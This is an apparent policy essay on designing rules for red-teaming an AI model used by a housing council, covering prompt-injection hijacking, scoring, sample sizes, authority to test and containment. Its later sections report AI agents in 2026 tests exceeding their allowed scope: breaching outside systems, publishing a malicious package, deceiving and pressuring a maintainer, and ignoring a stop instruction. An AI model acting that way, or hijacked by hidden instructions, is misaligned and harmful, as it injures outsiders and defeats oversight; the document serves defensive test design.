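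In *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014) had 24 professionals and 46 students test the same editor. Each person used only one method and had 90 minutes for everything, including writing any test cases. Here the exploratory testers found more than four times as many defects as those who worked from test cases.

| Experiment | Testers | Time | Defects per tester, exploratory / scripted | False reports per tester, exploratory / scripted |
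|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2007 | 79 students | 90 minutes per method, plus about 7 hours of writing test cases | 7.04 / 6.37 | About twice as many with scripts |
| Itkonen and Mäntylä | 51 students | No limit; on average 4.6 hours exploratory, 19.5 scripted | 5.47 / 6.06 | 1.84 / 2.90 |
| Afzal and colleagues | 24 professionals, 46 students | 90 minutes, including writing test cases | 8.34 / 1.83 | 0.77 / 1.26 (could be chance) |

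Together, the experiments suggest that the main drawback of a script is the time it takes to write. When testers had to write their scripts within the 90 minutes, scripted testing did very badly. When they could write them at leisure, it found about as many defects as exploratory testing but took roughly four times the work.

The repetition also includes a count of distinct defects, which the AI experiment lacks. The 51 students found 46 defects in total, 40 by exploring and 44 with scripted test cases. Of these, 38 were found with both methods, 2 only by exploring and 6 only with scripts. The severity and type of defects were also distributed similarly under the two methods. These figures give no sign that scripts narrowed the search.

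The third experiment suggests the opposite. Of the defects the explorers found, 10 per cent appear only when a tester combines three or more inputs, and 45 per cent were severe or critical. For the script users, the figures were 3 per cent and 26 per cent. Testers who are short of time may write test cases for simple situations first and never reach the complicated ones.

All these testers wrote their own scripts, so their test cases reflected their own ideas about where faults might be. Somebody else chose the council's forty questions, though, and the testers there had better ideas that they didn't use. A text editor is also easier to test than a language model, because it has a manual that describes correct behaviour and it generally does the same thing each time.

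In the repetition, the explorers worked from a written charter that listed the features to test, the goals and the user's point of view to adopt. It told them to apply the basic testing techniques they had learned, but it contained no actual tests. TAIRC proposes much the same arrangement for AI. The explorers did well with the charter, but no group worked without one, so the results don't show whether it helped. Some students still felt lost and didn't know which area to test next.

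### Fixed attacks and adapted ones

AI developers learn what testers usually try and train new models to resist known attacks, so a fixed list of attacks becomes less informative over time. A text editor has no opponent, and its faults don't change when developers learn what testers usually try.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, shows how large the difference can be. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute studied agent hijacking, the kind of attack the council overlooked, in which someone hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read.

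CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a public framework with simulated workplaces, tools and a stock of known attacks. The strongest of these attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time. The testers then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of tasks from one simulated workplace. On tasks they had kept aside, the strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other simulated settings.

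The model is old, so neither rate is a guide to current systems. The comparison also can't separate the effect of freedom from the effect of effort, because skilled people spent extra time on the new attacks and CAISI had no second team that spent the same time under tighter instructions. Still, an organiser who had allowed only the known attacks would have reported an 11 per cent success rate for a system that a determined attacker could hijack most of the time.

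The testers knew the model, the simulated tools, the malicious tasks the agent had to carry out and what counted as a hijacking, all of which were fixed. They were free to choose the wording of the attack, and changing that alone raised the rate of successful hijackings from 11 to 81 per cent.

A limit on attempts can hide weaknesses too. A language model may respond differently to the same input, so on a set of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 per cent when testers tried each attack once to 80 per cent when they tried it 25 times. A council rule allowing one try per attack would suit a scripted test, but it would not represent an attacker who can send the same letter every day.

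### Which details narrow a search

The evidence is strongest against limiting testers to a fixed list of attacks, especially one the developer has had time to study. A list can still be useful for checking whether an old fault has returned, provided testers may also go beyond it. Requiring testers to write out each attack in advance restricts them less, but in a short engagement it takes time they could spend attacking.

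Instructions that name a specific harm ensure that someone looks for it, but they lowered the success rate in two of the three domains. An organiser who cares about one particular harm should name it, but should not expect the result to cover related harms. Readers of the result therefore need to know what the instructions asked for.

Worked examples probably help attackers get started, but nobody has shown that they lead to a greater variety of failures. The case against definitions is even weaker, and reviewers need some definition to score results consistently. The council could give the detailed scoring criteria only to the people who judge the findings, and give its testers a plain statement of what it fears, such as a tenant's file reaching a stranger.

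None of these experiments varied the rules on permission, protecting other people or stopping a test. Feffer and colleagues did not change the activity guidelines in each template. The claims that such limits make testers timid, or that clear ones make them bolder, are still untested.

No single wording did best in every domain, so an organiser with several testers can use more than one. The council could give half of its testers a single sentence about tenants' privacy and the other half a longer brief with examples, let both groups attack the same version of the assistant for the same number of days, and compare the faults each group finds.

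## Fixing the decision and the target

Suppose the council's testers find that about one in fifty letters containing a hidden instruction gets the assistant to email a tenant's file to a stranger. How much this matters depends on what the council is deciding. If staff will approve every email before it is sent, the council might accept the fault for a small pilot and warn staff to look for it. If the assistant will send email without approval, one in fifty is far too often, because an attacker can send fifty letters. If the council only wants to check the supplier's promise that the assistant ignores hidden instructions, one confirmed leak shows that the promise is false.

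In *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, TAIRC wants organisers to settle which decision the red teaming will inform before they discuss attacks. An agency planning a pilot, a buyer checking a vendor's claim and a researcher looking for unfamiliar failures need different testers, different access and different standards of evidence.

### The owner and the decision rule

A decision rule states in advance which results would change what the decision owner does. If the council's director of housing would run the pilot whatever the testers found, the test can't inform that choice. The council should then cancel the test or use it to inform a decision that is still open, such as whether staff must approve each email.

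Writing the rule also brings out disagreements early. The director may think one leaked file rules out the pilot, while the supplier expects to fix leaks as they appear. This is easier to settle before either has a result to defend.

The rule can be one-sided. The director can commit to refusing automatic email after one confirmed leak and still keep the right to refuse it if the testers find none, since they may have missed one.

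An owner also needs the power to act. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues warn that a company's own red team may never recommend blocking a release, because it has a conflict of interest, while outside teams that might recommend it often can't enforce it. Naming an owner lets outsiders see who had the choice and what that person stood to lose, though it doesn't remove the conflict.

### Purposes and targets in early exercises

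That survey, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, is now mainly useful as history. It covers 104 research papers and six exercises: the tests of GPT-4, the event at DEF CON, Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, DeepMind's tests of Gopher, and Anthropic's tests of its first Claude model and of Claude 2.

Some exercises were meant to find specific risks to national security, but broader purposes, such as finding any "harmful" behaviour, were more common. Some of what organisers called red teaming was closer to open experimentation to find out what a model could do. The targets also differed, and some experts tested versions without the usual safety guardrails. In the research papers, some attackers could only type prompts, while others could tamper with a model's training data. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms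 that nearly everyone would recognise, such as leaks of private data.

All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led the developers to withhold the model. The developers also took steps to reduce the risks, so they may have been right to release, but Feffer and colleagues found that outsiders often couldn't tell whether those steps were sufficient. They proposed questions for organisers to answer before an exercise, including which version is being tested, which guardrails are in place and what level of risk is acceptable.

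In all six exercises in the survey, however, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Testers can evidently find real faults without a precise purpose, but other people then find it harder to use the findings. This problem has continued since the survey. In their later review of 228 exercises, Feffer and colleagues call results uninterpretable when the organisers don't publish the instructions behind them.

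### What identifies the target

A model's name is rarely enough to identify a target. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the work of Microsoft's red team as imitating real attacks on end-to-end systems, which goes beyond testing the safety of the model alone. For the council's assistant, at least eight things could change a result.

| Component | What the council should record | Why it matters |
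|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact release of the model | A new release may resist old attacks and be open to new ones |
| Instructions | The supplier's standing instructions, in full | One sentence about confidentiality may stop a leak |
| Filters | Which filters are on, and how strict they are | A mail filter may block a leak that the model alone would allow |
| Retrieval sources | The files and guidance the assistant can search | It can't leak a file it can't reach |
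| Memory | What it keeps from earlier conversations | One tenant's letter may affect another tenant's case |
| Tools | Email, file search and anything else it can operate | Without email, the same attack produces only text |
| Permissions | Whose access rights the assistant uses | A manager's account opens more files than a clerk's |
| Sampling settings | The settings that control randomness | Rare answers may become more common |

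TAIRC recommends adding the date, the interface and the language. If a supplier refuses to disclose a component, TAIRC recommends that testers report the gap as a limitation rather than fill it with an assumption.

The sampling setting in the last row of the table can reverse a result. Temperature, for example, controls how random a model's choice of words is. In an invented example with ten attack letters, two always work at a low temperature and eight never do, while at a high temperature each letter works on one try in five. A tester who sends every letter once should expect two successes at either temperature. An attacker who sends every letter fifty times still succeeds with only two at the low temperature, but almost certainly succeeds with all ten at the high one. If the council has said it will reject an assistant that more than half the letters can defeat within fifty tries, the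 assistant passes at the low temperature and fails at the high one.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a less extreme version of this in two old models, Llama 2 7B and 13B. They tried 100 harmful prompts under 49 settings. A single try succeeded about 20 per cent of the time under most settings, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the temperature.

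They also reused 160 prompts from another team, which had reported a 31 per cent success rate on the smaller model with one try per prompt. When they repeated each prompt 50 times at a high temperature, using no other technique, the rate was 83 per cent. The two teams used different judges, so part of the gap may come from the scoring. Still, a reader who saw only one of these figures would judge the model very differently depending on which it was. The rules therefore need to fix the number of tries along with the settings, or at least require testers to report both.

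### Three kinds of test and the claims they support

A decision also determines what kind of test the council needs. NIST separated three kinds of test in the pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. One of its three scenarios was a TV guide that had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for systems that hold private or dangerous information. The table follows the definitions in the pilot report by NIST (2025), and the last two columns list what those definitions imply.

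| Kind of test | What happened with the TV guide | What a result can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | The application received three set questions about *Friends* | It handles these prompts well or badly | It would resist a determined attacker |
| Red teaming | People tried to make it reveal spoilers or withhold harmless facts | People with this skill, access and time could, or didn't, make it fail | Ordinary users will meet the failure this often |
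| Field testing | People asked about a series they wanted to watch | Users like these had these experiences, this often | It is safe from attack |

The red-teaming part involved 51 people between December 2024 and January 2025. TAIRC notes that NIST said it had not designed this part to imitate real use.

NIST published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

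| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application did worst in a different kind of test. A buyer who saw only the model tests would worry about the meal planner, while one who saw only the field tests would worry more about the TV guide. NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another because their tasks differed. Comparing scores within a row also requires some caution, because the meal planner's 6.30 comes from only eight prompts and the TV guide's field score is high mainly because of users' questionnaire answers. When assessors judged only whether the application had broken a guardrail, they gave all three applications a lower risk score in field testing than in red teaming, as one would expect if attackers cause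 more failures than ordinary users do.

If the council wants to know how often tenants will get bad advice, it needs something like a field test. A red team is the right choice for finding out whether a hostile letter can extract a file. Neither would amount to certification, and NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* explicitly excludes using ARIA for that purpose.

### What 300 clean attempts show

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and the assistant never leaks a file. If it fails on a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of no failures in 300 is (1 − *p*)^300. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5 per cent:

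(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The upper limit is therefore about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Medical researchers estimate this limit with the shortcut 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the shortcut for trials in which no patient had a given side effect, but also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

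A 1 per cent limit may not be much comfort, because an attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries. To bring the limit down to one in a thousand, the council would need about 3,000 clean attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a clean run is weak evidence about rare harms. A clean run of 520 attempts is 0.77 times as likely with a system that fails once in 1,000 attempts as with one that fails once in 2,000, so it barely helps to tell them apart.

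The calculation also depends on conditions that red teaming rarely meets, such as independence between attempts. If the 300 attempts are 30 variations on each of ten ideas, and each idea works either in all its variations or in none, the testers have made only ten independent trials. The limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent, and it applies to ideas for attacks rather than to individual letters.

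The other condition is that the attempts come from the population the council cares about. If the council drew 300 letters at random from last year's post and the assistant handled them all without a leak, the 1 per cent limit would apply to letters like last year's. Testers choose each attack because they think it might work, and adapt the next one based on the last, rather than drawing them at random. A run of failed attacks therefore doesn't put a percentage limit on leaks from ordinary letters or from attacks that someone else might invent.

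It can still be good evidence if the testers are good. Kaur suggests asking how often a team would break a weak system and how often it would break a strong one. Suppose a team breaks 90 per cent of weak systems and 10 per cent of strong ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is weak fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1 divided by 0.9). If the team also breaks 85 per cent of strong systems, the odds fall only to two thirds. These rates are invented, and hardly any organiser knows the real ones. The council could get a rough idea by giving its testers a second copy of the assistant with a few faults planted in it, as the researchers who studied the text editor jEdit did.

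### Writing the scoring rule before the results

In the ARIA pilot, assessors judged whether an application had broken a guardrail. Before calibration, NIST counted 185 "yes" answers, 445 "no" and 111 "unable to determine", plus 223 cases where an earlier answer meant that the question didn't arise or couldn't be settled. Violations were 29 per cent of the "yes" and "no" answers, 25 per cent when the undecided answers are included in the total, and 19 per cent of all 964 cases. Counting every undecided answer as a violation and leaving out the 223 cases gives 40 per cent.

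Each of these figures can be defended, but once the results are in, everyone involved can work out which rule suits them. The council's supplier might argue that an email to the wrong council department is not a leak, and a tester whose pay depends on findings might argue that it is. Writing the rule beforehand prevents anyone from choosing it for the result it gives, though the rule could still be a bad one.

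Organisers should also check how the rule works in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. They also give an example of two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that correctly classifies 80 per cent of each system's answers. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, the measured failure rates are 46 and 60 per cent. Organisers can rarely correct such errors afterwards unless they kept very detailed records.

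NIST did not decide how the assessors' questions would map onto the quality it wanted to measure until after testing. In future, it plans to decide this while designing the questions.

A fixed rule will miss failures that nobody foresaw. The council can leave the original count unchanged and report new kinds of failure separately, noting that the testers defined them after seeing the results.

### Exploration before there is a decision

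Some testing starts before anyone knows what decision it will inform. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want red teaming to begin when an organisation first considers using AI, and to ask whether it needs AI at all. At that point there may be no version or filter to record. Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a kind of failure can happen but doesn't measure how often. An organisation can't set a threshold in advance for a kind of failure it hasn't thought of.

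TAIRC answers that exploring unfamiliar failures in order to design a later test is itself a purpose. This keeps the requirement but makes it very easy to meet, since any team can say it will decide what to test next. For exploratory work, it seems better to drop the decision rule and keep the requirements that are still useful, which are a description of whatever the testers used and a named person who will read the findings by a certain date. The rules should also forbid citing the exercise as grounds for approving a system.

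### A serious finding that the decision doesn't cover

Suppose the council has said it will refuse the pilot if the assistant leaks files, and a tester notices that the assistant gives tenants the wrong deadline for appealing against a refused claim. No file has leaked, so a director who followed that rule literally would approve the pilot, and some tenants would lose their right to appeal.

NIST allowed for such findings by asking its red teamers whether they had produced generally harmful outcomes outside the scenario. Adding a question to a form is easy, but somebody has to act on the answers. The council can require the director to reply in writing to every serious finding outside the rule before she decides. If a finding concerns something she doesn't control, such as a fault that affects other councils, she has to pass it to someone who does.

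### Whether a named decision narrows the search

Testers who know that the council is worried about leaks will look for leaks and may never notice the appeal deadline. A decision owner who wants the pilot to go ahead could also choose a narrow question because the assistant is likely to pass. In the experiment with 45 sets of instructions, naming a narrower harm changed how often attacks succeeded, which gives some support to the worry about narrow questions.

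Leaving the purpose vague does not reliably produce varied attacks. In the early exercises that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, organisers often set broad aims hoping for variety, but some testers with little time kept returning to the same area because harmful answers were easy to get there.

The decision rule is mainly for the people who will use the result. Testers need to know the target and what they may do to it, but they don't all need to know what would make the director refuse. The council could tell only half of them, or reserve two days of a ten-day test for anything the testers find suspicious. Neither option would fully remove the decision's influence on the test, because it will already have affected which experts the council hired and which version it gave them. A team chosen for its skill with email attacks may not know when a tenant's right to appeal expires.

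### Draft clauses for the council

The council's rules on these two elements could fit on about a page.

1. **Decision.** By 30 June the council will decide whether to run a six-month pilot of the assistant, and whether the assistant may send email without staff approval.
2. **Owner.** The director of housing makes both decisions and publishes her reasons. The supplier may comment on the findings but has no vote.
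3. **Decision rule.** If testers cause one confirmed leak, the director will not allow automatic email. If they cause a confirmed leak that staff reviewing the emails also fail to catch, she will not run the pilot. A clean result does not oblige her to approve anything.
4. **Target.** The supplier provides the version it intends to use in the pilot and lists its model release, instructions, filters, retrieval sources, memory, tools, permissions and sampling settings. It marks anything it will not disclose. The invented case files and the email tool that delivers nothing outside the test are the only planned differences from the pilot.
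5. **Changes.** If the supplier changes any listed component during the test, it tells the test leader the same day. Testers report results from before and after the change separately, and repeat any confirmed leak on the new version.
6. **Scoring.** A leak is any message that would have carried a tenant's name, address or income to someone with no right to see it. It is confirmed when a second tester reproduces it within 25 tries. Two judges who don't work for the supplier score each case separately, and a third settles disagreements. Undecided cases appear in the report under their own heading.
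7. **Other findings.** Testers report any serious problem they notice, whether or not it involves a leak. The director answers each one in writing before she decides.
8. **Claims.** Nobody may present the share of successful attacks as the rate at which tenants will experience failures, or a clean result as proof that the assistant is safe.

The limit of 25 tries in clause 6 is a compromise. A leak that happens once in fifty tries has about a 40 per cent chance of recurring within 25, so the council would probably fail to confirm the fault described at the start. If the director regards a leak that rare as serious, she should allow 150 tries, which would reproduce it about 95 per cent of the time.

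## Authority to test, and the boundary that protects others

The council's testers know which version of the assistant to attack and what the director of housing will do with the result. They still need permission to attack the assistant. The tenants never agreed to a test and need protection from it.

The rules set out who has authority to permit an act and, separately, a safety boundary that limits whom the act may affect.

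A test can go wrong if the tester lacks permission or if it affects people it should protect, and either is enough. Suppose a tester, with everyone's permission, sends the assistant a letter containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant emails a real tenant's file to a stranger. The tester did only what the council allowed, but the test exposed the tenant's information. Suppose another tester notices a way into the supplier's billing system and looks round without changing anything. This may harm nobody, but the tester had no permission to enter the system.

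### Why permission stops at the owner

The council can let people attack its own systems because it can waive its right to keep them out, but it can't waive that right on anyone else's behalf. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is likewise unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control it or has consent from someone who is. In a commentary on a 2026 incident at OpenAI, Simon Blanchette applies the principle to AI tests. A company's permission to attack its own network doesn't extend to a third party's network, however good the company's intentions.

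It can be hard to tell where one owner's system ends. The council owns its case files and email accounts, but the supplier runs the assistant, probably renting computers from a cloud company and a language model from an AI developer. Some of these companies may publish terms that allow customers to run such tests, and the council would have to ask the others for permission. Every email the assistant sends arrives on a mail server that belongs to somebody else.

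### A disputed permission in Iowa

In the early hours of 11 September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn set off an alarm in the courthouse of Dallas County, Iowa. They worked for Coalfire, a security firm that the state's court administration had hired to test its buildings. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the contract allowed them to impersonate staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but not to force doors open or interfere with alarms.

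The two men waited for the police and showed them a letter with the names and phone numbers of state employees who could confirm their story. The deputies called some of them and seemed satisfied. Six officers told the testers they were free to go, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026).

Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived. The testers had used a tool to open a door, and he took this to mean they had forced it. He also accused them of trying to switch off the alarm, which Coalfire denies. One person named in the letter didn't answer the phone, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission to break in. The testers spent nearly 24 hours in custody on burglary charges, which prosecutors later reduced to trespass and dropped in January 2020.

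According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), Leonard's more basic objection was that he controlled the courthouse and only he could authorise such work there. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, later told KrebsOnSecurity that when the company did the work, it hadn't understood that the state owned some things and the county others.

Better drafting would have settled part of the dispute. The contract could have specified whether opening a latch with a tool counted as forcing a door. It could also have been clearer about hours. Court officials said they had not expected tests outside business hours, but De Mercurio and Wynn say the client specifically asked for covert entry at night. However, no wording from the state could establish that it was entitled to authorize tests of a building the county might control, so someone had to ask the county.

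The client had also told Coalfire not to warn the local police. That makes sense if the test is meant to show how officers react, but it meant the two men had only a letter and a few phone calls in the middle of the night to prove they had permission. That kind of proof was enough during the test of the state's Judicial Branch Building, where a state trooper came across them, checked their authorisation and let them carry on. McAndrew said Coalfire would probably insist on telling law enforcement before future tests of public buildings. An organiser who wants to keep the test a surprise could tell one senior officer and nobody on patrol.

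In January 2026 the county and Leonard agreed to pay the two men $600,000 (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). De Mercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised. But it isn't a court ruling, and it doesn't decide who had the power to permit a test of the courthouse. The two men also say that Iowa responded by severely restricting such tests, so the confusion over authority may have deprived the state of later tests as well as that night's work.

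Not everyone in the profession took Coalfire's side. Chris Nickerson, who runs another testing firm, blamed such arrests on poor planning and contracts. He said new testers have no standard list to remind them to ask whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agree.

### Researchers without a contract

Many people who test AI systems have no client. They open an ordinary account and look for faults, which the developer's terms of use may forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) argued that researchers hold back because they fear losing their accounts or being sued. The paper asked developers for a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's policy for reporting faults. It also asked for a technical safe harbour, which would protect those testers' accounts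 from suspension, for instance by letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for them.

A safe harbour is permission to test that a developer gives in advance to people it has never met. As with any other permission, the developer can give up its own right to sue, but it can't bind a prosecutor or the owner of a website that a researcher's chatbot attacks.

Two later developer programmes were narrower. In August 2024 Anthropic invited selected researchers to attack a new safeguard before its release. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to vetted applicants for a single reusable prompt that would defeat GPT-5's protections against biological misuse. In both cases the company chose the target and the testers, whereas Longpre and colleagues also wanted to protect people who investigate something the company would rather leave alone. Developers can fairly reply that a request for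 a poison recipe looks the same from a researcher as from a poisoner. If independent bodies vouched for researchers, that would address part of that concern, but it would leave out people with no institution behind them.

### Tests that reached outsiders in 2026

In Iowa, people disagreed about who could give permission. In several AI tests in 2026, the organisers had the right to test on their own machines, but the effects spread beyond them. The attackers were AI agents, meaning language models that use tools and work through many steps without help.

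Anthropic disclosed its cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. SC Media describes a similar failure in a test that OpenAI ran with Irregular. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its own case in *Incident Report*, and OpenAI published an account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

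| Test | What the organisers authorised | What they assumed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with Irregular | Attacks on invented companies in a private network | The network had no internet connection | Someone had misconfigured it, and the connection was open |
| OpenAI with Irregular | An attack on an invented target in an isolated network | The same | The same, and the invented target shared its name with a real site |
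| AISI | Work on a cyber challenge, with open internet access | Agents would not turn on outsiders | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| OpenAI's own test | Attacks inside a sealed environment | The seal would hold | Agents broke out and reached Hugging Face and other companies |

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI hadn't anticipated behaviour this severe, so the institute presumably expected the agents to use the internet more or less as a careful person would.

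Counts of Anthropic's incidents differ because the company revised its total. By 30 July, it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs, four of which involved attacks on the same company. It then found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts the first review had missed, so in its September assessment it counts four incidents across seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

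Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor guide to how agents behave with an open connection, because Anthropic reviewed every run in which a model could have got online, whether or not it did. AISI's agents all had internet access, and about 8 per cent of their runs included an unsanctioned action. But AISI had switched off some safeguards and set a task that required hacking, so its figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary products either.

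Anthropic's case had real effects on outsiders. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, got into a company's database and extracted several hundred rows. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in the public registry from which programmers install Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's systems.

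### A boundary in words

Anthropic had told the models in every prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but no prompt stated which systems were in scope or where the models could look. Once the description of the environment was false, it probably made things worse, because a model that believed it had a reason to treat any real website as part of the exercise. Models often recognise when they are being tested, but in these runs they mistook real systems for part of a test, or at least wrote as if they had.

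Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open.

It is harder to tell whether a clear instruction would have been enough. In July Anthropic thought the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompts had explained the scope, and it blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up. By September it had revised its view of the models' part, concluding that they had read evidence in ways that suited the task and had pursued it recklessly. Researchers had restarted the runs from various points and altered the evidence each model saw. Opus 4.7 had originally recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope.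 When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 kept going when they made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

So a written scope might well have stopped Opus 4.7, but it is much less likely to stop Mythos 5. Anthropic later built simulated versions of the exercises, including one whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. In its replication of the original exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so these rates may not carry over to the real internet.

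A list of bans also leaves gaps. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a smaller incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5, while doing practice tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, which the police system flagged as spam. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but nobody had thought to rule out submitting forms. In another test, the same model was told to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

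AISI's boundary was even weaker. It deliberately left the connection open as part of the test, and nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' summary of the technical report. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer. The maintainer refused, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and mentions no known harm. AISI's authority to let agents use its own computers and connection did not extend to anything they did to the maintainer.

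### A barrier that stopped being reliable

OpenAI's own test had a physical boundary, a technical barrier that should have held whatever the agents tried. The contents page of OpenAI's technical report describes the environment as secure. It also lists two earlier events. In May, agents had used shared software to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they had compromised it and caused an outage. The breach of Hugging Face followed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

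It may have been reasonable to trust the barrier in April. By early July the agents had broken part of the equipment around them, so someone should have checked the barrier again before the next run. Besides setting a safety boundary at the start of a test, the rules have to name a person who checks that the barrier still works and specify how often.

Hugging Face saw only an intruder. It reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly five days before OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. Coalfire's testers had a letter to show the deputies, even though their permission was disputed, but OpenAI's agents had no permission from Hugging Face at all.

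### Realism and containment

AISI had a reason to test an AI agent on the open internet. It wants to know what a model could do for an attacker, and attackers have internet access. An agent in a sealed network may fail only because it lacks a tool or piece of information, and the evaluator will then underestimate it. If a government or developer relies on that result to release the model, the release exposes many more people to harm than the handful the test might have affected.

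AISI's incident supports this argument. A sealed network contains only what its builders thought to include, and they would hardly have invented a software volunteer for the agents to deceive unless they already expected deception. The institute learned something it hadn't known to look for, as is usual in open-ended testing.

The first reason to contain a test is to protect outsiders, who did not agree to it, gain nothing from it directly, and may never find out about it. When Anthropic contacted the companies whose systems its models had entered, neither of the two it initially reached had noticed anything. Blanchette points out that Hugging Face had good defences and could reconstruct the attack, while a small business might have had neither the tools to notice it nor the records to reconstruct it. An organiser can accept risks to its own systems in exchange for better information, but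 not risks to a stranger's, for the same reason that it can't authorise an attack on the stranger's network.

The lack of permission from outsiders seems a decisive reason to seal a test in which an agent might attack or deceive them, because even a large public benefit doesn't replace that permission. Sealing the test still loses information, so the organiser should tell readers what the agents could not reach. A clean result may be partly due to those limits.

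Testers can also get much of the realism without involving strangers. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, suggests starting with simulated networks and imitation services, then moving to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. Outside access would come last and rarely, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval for any action that changes something. Now that AISI has seen an agent put pressure on a maintainer, it could build an imitation maintainer. But the next surprise may involve something nobody has thought to imitate, so working in stages reduces the conflict between realism and protecting outsiders but doesn't end it.

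By default, Anthropic's outside testers run cyber tests without internet access. The only outside connection is to the model itself, and the testers verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the testers first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. In October, Anthropic cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline.

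### When the tester is an AI agent

Organisers increasingly use AI agents to attack other AI systems, and the council's testers might want an agent to write and send thousands of letters. Anthropic's cyber exercises matched part of TAIRC's general advice for testers, in that each had a fixed objective and no prescribed method, but they lacked the stated scope and working barrier. These two safeguards matter more as organisers give testers more freedom over method, especially when the testers are agents.

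Blanchette argues that human testers recognise when to stop, whereas an agent pursuing a goal may treat the limits of the test as another obstacle. This contrast is slightly overstated, since Coalfire's testers and the sheriff read the same ban on forcing doors in opposite ways. But when the alarm went off, the testers stayed and waited for someone to question them. A person who is unsure can also ring the client, and risks their career and perhaps their liberty by overstepping.

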